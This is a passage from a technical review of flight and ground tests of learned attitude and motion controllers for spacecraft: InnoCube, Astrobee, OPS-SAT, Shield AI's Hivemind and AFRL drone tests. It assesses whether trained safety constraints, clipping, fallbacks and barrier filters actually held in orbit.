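Under this rule, a paper that reports both randomised simulations and a laboratory test appears only in the laboratory row, so the table doesn't show how many papers used randomised simulation. Lu and colleagues do not intend the order of the rows as a ranking of maturity. Two of the three orbital papers describe the same test on the International Space Station, so the three papers cover two flights. To count as orbital, a policy has to run on the spacecraft and use real measurements to influence the spacecraft's control or decisions. The Carruthers scheduler is used in operations but runs on the ground, so it does not count.

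Only 14 papers, about 7%, fall into the first four rows. Even when an experiment used hardware, a learned policy did not necessarily control it. Lu and colleagues describe a formation-flying study by Jin and colleagues in which eight vehicles floated on air bearings and followed precomputed trajectories instead of running the learned policy live.

Some ground tests include a fault. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies for Underactuated Satellite Attitude Control* (2025) trains policies for a small satellite with three reaction wheels and runs them on flight-like hardware, while a real-time computer simulates the satellite's motion. In one of the manoeuvres shown, control about one axis has failed. The policies reached their targets with no input indicating which actuators worked. These results are useful evidence about pointing after a failure, but not about whether the policies satisfy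 constraints.

### InnoCube: limits that changed after training

InnoCube is a 4.2 kg satellite launched in January 2025. Its team trained a policy in simulation to turn the satellite to a given orientation and hold it there, sending one set of wheel commands per second. The team tightened the safety limits after uploading the policy but before its first test.

| Limit | First policy's training | First flight | Later flights |
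|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel speed | 16,400 rpm | 1,000 rpm on two axes, 500 on the third | 1,500 rpm on two axes, 700 on the third |
| Change in wheel speed each second | 336 rpm | 50 rpm | 100 rpm |
| Satellite's turning rate, per axis | No limit | 20° per second | 20° per second |

The team flew the policy anyway on 30 October 2025. Software clipped its commands to the new wheel limits. A separate monitor, the Safety Cage, compared telemetry with the limits and would have switched the controller off after a violation. Switching off is safe for InnoCube because its solar panels produce enough power even when it tumbles.

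The satellite was already turning at about 2° per second on two axes when the test began, whereas every training run had started at rest. It reached its target in 114 seconds and stayed within 1° on each axis for the remaining 276 seconds. According to *LeLaR*, this was the first successful test of an AI-based attitude controller in orbit. The policy completed its task under limits it had never met in training, but the clipping, rather than the policy, enforced the wheel limits.

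Clipping the wheels also restricts how fast the satellite can turn. If the satellite starts at rest with its wheels stopped, its angular momentum about each axis stays equal and opposite to that of the wheel, apart from small outside disturbances. The highest turning rate is therefore

$$\omega_{\max} = \frac{J_{\text{wheel}}\;\Omega_{\max}}{J_{\text{satellite}}},$$

where $J$ is the moment of inertia and $\Omega_{\max}$ the highest wheel speed. With InnoCube's published values, the later limits allow about 12° per second on two axes and 24° on the third. From such a start, no policy could break the 20° limit on the first two axes, whatever it commanded. Any initial spin adds to these rates.

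For the later flights, the team trained the policy further with the new limits in the simulator and added penalties for turning faster than 10° per second, half the shutdown limit, and for abrupt changes in command. The Safety Cage never intervened in any experiment, but this does not show how much the policy and the clipping each contributed to that result.

Several conditions in orbit were new to this policy as well. After being switched on, each wheel did not respond to commands for a random time of up to about 20 seconds. Wheels also responded poorly near zero speed, and their speed readings sometimes jumped, once by about 185 rpm. The simulator modeled none of these effects, and the team deliberately left it unchanged to test whether the policy could handle them.

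On 8 December, one wheel twice failed to respond to commands for several seconds and then suddenly sped up. The satellite took 132 seconds to settle. Five days later, it began a manoeuvre at 6.2° per second about one axis, slightly outside the trained range of ±5°, and settled in 58 seconds despite delays in the wheels. These are real but fairly mild examples of unfamiliar dynamics and starting states, since the wheels eventually responded and there was time to wait for them.

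The best-known result comes from 17 December, when the policy performed seven manoeuvres in one 15-minute session. One started from wherever the satellite was pointing, and the other six were turns of 120°. To pass, the satellite had to stay within 1° of its target on all three axes for at least 15 seconds. The policy passed all seven tests. Two days earlier, InnoCube's standard controller, which uses a fixed formula to compute torque from the pointing error and turning rate, had passed three out of seven.

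In a second set of six different turns, the learned policy passed all six and the standard controller passed two. The standard controller would have passed every turn with a tolerance of 1.8° in the first set and 2° in the second. Engineers had tuned it by hand for a mission that needed accuracy of only about 17°, and nobody retuned it for the comparison. *LeLaR* therefore treats the comparison as context, and the results do not show that learning beats a well-tuned conventional controller.

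The policy also took longer to settle in orbit than in simulation, averaging 66 seconds over the seven manoeuvres compared with 34 in simulations of the same turns. The orbital figure depends on the satellite's estimate of its own orientation, which came only from adding up gyroscope readings. Gyroscope drift would shift that estimate without appearing as a pointing error.

Thirteen successes in a row are also too few to establish a low failure rate. Even if the manoeuvres were independent, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate would be about 21%. They were not fully independent, because they took place in two short sessions with the same wheels.

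### Astrobee: a failed docking and a fallback

Astrobee is a cube-shaped robot, about 30 cm wide, that flies inside the space station using electric fans. In a test on 27 May 2025, part of the US Naval Research Laboratory's APIARY experiment, a learned policy replaced the robot's standard motion controller (Chapin, Stewart and colleagues, 2025). In about seven minutes, the robot undocked, turned one way and back, moved half a metre and tried twice to dock again.

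On the first docking attempt, the robot's position error exceeded a threshold the team had set for the policy. The software switched to the standard controller, which held the robot in place. An operator then started a second attempt, and the robot docked while the communication link was down.

Stewart, Chapin and colleagues (2025) report in *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment* that the undocking fell short of its commanded 0.5 metres but was within the tolerance of 10 cm in position and 20° in orientation. The learned policy was less accurate than the standard controller, both in ground tests and in the comparison for the flight. The team had aimed for a quick demonstration and left further tuning for later.

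Training included no constraint in the sense used here. The reward fell with the square of the robot's speed, so flying faster lowered the reward but broke no rule. The simulated robot flew in empty space, without walls or a dock. Training varied the robot's goal and its mass. The mass ranged up to 1.5 kg above or below about 9 kg because the team did not know whether the robot would carry a payload. The task grew harder over 22 levels. In simulation, the policy used in flight reached 92% of its goals, while a policy trained without these levels reached fewer than 10%.

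One failure in eight manoeuvres is thus close to what the simulations predicted, but the simulations probably did not include its cause. Chapin and colleagues could not determine the cause from the data, but they suspect that the robot misjudged its own position, possibly because of the station's movement. Stewart and colleagues do not list such errors among the conditions varied in training, so if the suspicion is right, the policy had not been trained on this kind of sensor fault.

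The fallback worked without a diagnosis of the cause, which is its main advantage over a rule written for one fault. But the standard controller uses the same position estimate as the policy, so if the estimate had kept drifting, the robot could have drifted with it while appearing to hold still. The fallback also reacted to an error that had already occurred, whereas the safety filters described earlier are designed to predict and prevent errors.

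### OPS-SAT and the Shield AI test

In 2022, an Airbus team prepared to run HOPAS on OPS-SAT, an ESA satellite for software experiments. HOPAS is a program that adds a neural network's correction to a conventional attitude controller and keeps learning in flight. Carrillo Barrenechea, Karsli Terjan and colleagues (2023) report in *Enabling AI-in-the-Loop AOCS Algorithms on In-Flight Hardware* that neither closed-loop control nor the learning algorithm had yet run in orbit, so this work is not a third demonstration.

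ESA's *HOPAS on OPS-SAT* (2022) reports that technical and scheduling problems, including corrupted file systems, prevented the team from testing the algorithm. The team instead tested the connection between the experimental computer and the attitude-control hardware. It also sent a preset sequence of wheel speeds that did not depend on how the satellite responded. The satellite appeared to turn in the right order, but its turning rate drifted for reasons the team could not explain.

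The test still showed that measurements can arrive late or not at all, which matters for any policy or filter. The software needed new attitude measurements about once or twice a second. In one three-hour run, 17% of requests took more than 2 seconds, the slowest took 13.35 seconds, and the connection failed completely for the last hour. A docking spacecraft closing at 0.4 m/s would travel more than 5 metres during the slowest request. The team changed its software to command no torque when a measurement was old, which is reasonable for a slowly turning satellite but would not stop a docking spacecraft already moving towards its target.

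A more recent test is documented first-hand but adds little about constraints. On 24 August 2026, Shield AI (2026) announced that its autonomy software, Hivemind, had run aboard a satellite owned by NOVI Space, using a simulation and autonomy framework from the company Sedaro. Military Periscope's *Shield AI and Sedaro Test Artificial Intelligence on NOVI Satellite* (2026) reports that Hivemind carried out 189 commands in 24 hours to manage images, spacecraft health and pointing while it led a constellation of six satellites.

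The test suggests that autonomy software can manage a satellite for a day. Judging whether constraints from training held would require knowing whether a learned policy chose the commands, which limits applied in training and in flight, and how often the software came close to breaking them. A count of commands provides none of this information, so the test should not be grouped with InnoCube and Astrobee as evidence about learned constraints.

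### Drones in place of spacecraft

The US Air Force Research Laboratory has tested spacecraft inspection policies on drones, which cost much less to lose. In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, a computer simulates a spacecraft flying around its target, and a drone in a caged room traces the same path on a smaller scale. The researchers trained the policies without safety constraints, then added a barrier filter to enforce rules on collisions, distance and speed.

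In the simpler set of tests, the policy and filter received the simulated spacecraft's position and the drone only followed along, so the drone's own errors could not affect the decisions. The filter often slowed one policy down. The spacecraft then flew closer to its target, missed some of the points it should have inspected, and needed 10 m/s less velocity change.

The more informative tests fed the drone's measured position back to the controllers. The researchers deliberately used a conventional controller that steered straight at the target. The filter let the spacecraft enter the forbidden zone but kept it near the 10-metre boundary. The researchers suggest using a robust barrier function instead.

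The scaling may have made this test harsher than a real inspection. One centimetre in the room stood for 65 centimetres in space, and one second stood for ten. An error of 1 cm/s in the drone's speed therefore became 6.5 cm/s for the simulated spacecraft, whose speed limit 10 metres from the target is only about 22 cm/s. A spacecraft with good relative navigation might have much smaller errors, so the experiment shows that the filter is sensitive to measurement errors but not how often it would fail in orbit.

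The learned policy also behaved differently with measured positions. Its thrust commands fluctuated constantly, and after one lap the drone left its expected path and headed for the wall. A second filter, based on the drone's dynamics, prevented a collision. This happened with and without the inspection filter.

That filter did not intervene, because its inspection constraints covered only the spacecraft's speed and its distance from the target. It allowed distances of up to 1,000 metres, and the wall was near a point about 70 metres from the target on the simulated scale. The drone was safe because engineers had listed the wall in a different filter.

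### Letting operators set the limits

The drone tests were part of the laboratory's STARS (Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Spacecraft) programme. In the STARS design, operators set the limits and a filter enforces them on the learned policy's commands. Operators can therefore correct a badly chosen limit, or adapt a rule to a new mission, without retraining the network. InnoCube had a similar arrangement, and its operators changed the wheel limits by command from the ground.

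Changing a limit during a manoeuvre is harder. Suppose a 12 kg spacecraft with a 1-newton thruster is moving at 0.4 m/s when an operator lowers its speed limit to 0.2 m/s. It immediately violates the new limit and needs at least 2.4 seconds of full braking to comply. If an operator enlarges a keep-out zone from 10 to 15 metres while the spacecraft is 12 metres away, the spacecraft is already inside the new zone. Before accepting a new limit, the software should check that the spacecraft can satisfy it from its current state, and offer a safe transition if it cannot. The drone tests used fixed limits, so they did not test such changes.

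### How a flight could test the constraints themselves

Both flights tested a policy in conditions its simulator had not covered, and both policies mostly completed their tasks. This is evidence that learned control can work despite modest differences between simulation and orbit. The flights provide less evidence that trained constraints hold, because InnoCube's clipping prevented some violations whatever the policy did, and Astrobee's policy was not trained with a constraint. Neither flight used a shield or a barrier filter, so the guarantees of those methods remain untested in orbit.

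InnoCube could provide much of the missing evidence without new hardware. It can store several networks and switch between them, so its team could fly the first policy and the retrained one through the same turns and compare their highest turning rates. The wheel limits would have to be loose enough for a bad policy to exceed 20° per second, and the Safety Cage would still have to be able to switch that policy off.

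The team could then repeat the turns with an artificial fault, such as software that passes on only 60% of the torque commanded for one wheel. Carrillo Barrenechea and colleagues point out that experimental satellites make it possible to imitate failures and disturbances in software. At seven manoeuvres per session, about 43 sessions without a violation would lower the upper bound on the violation rate to 1% for that policy and fault.
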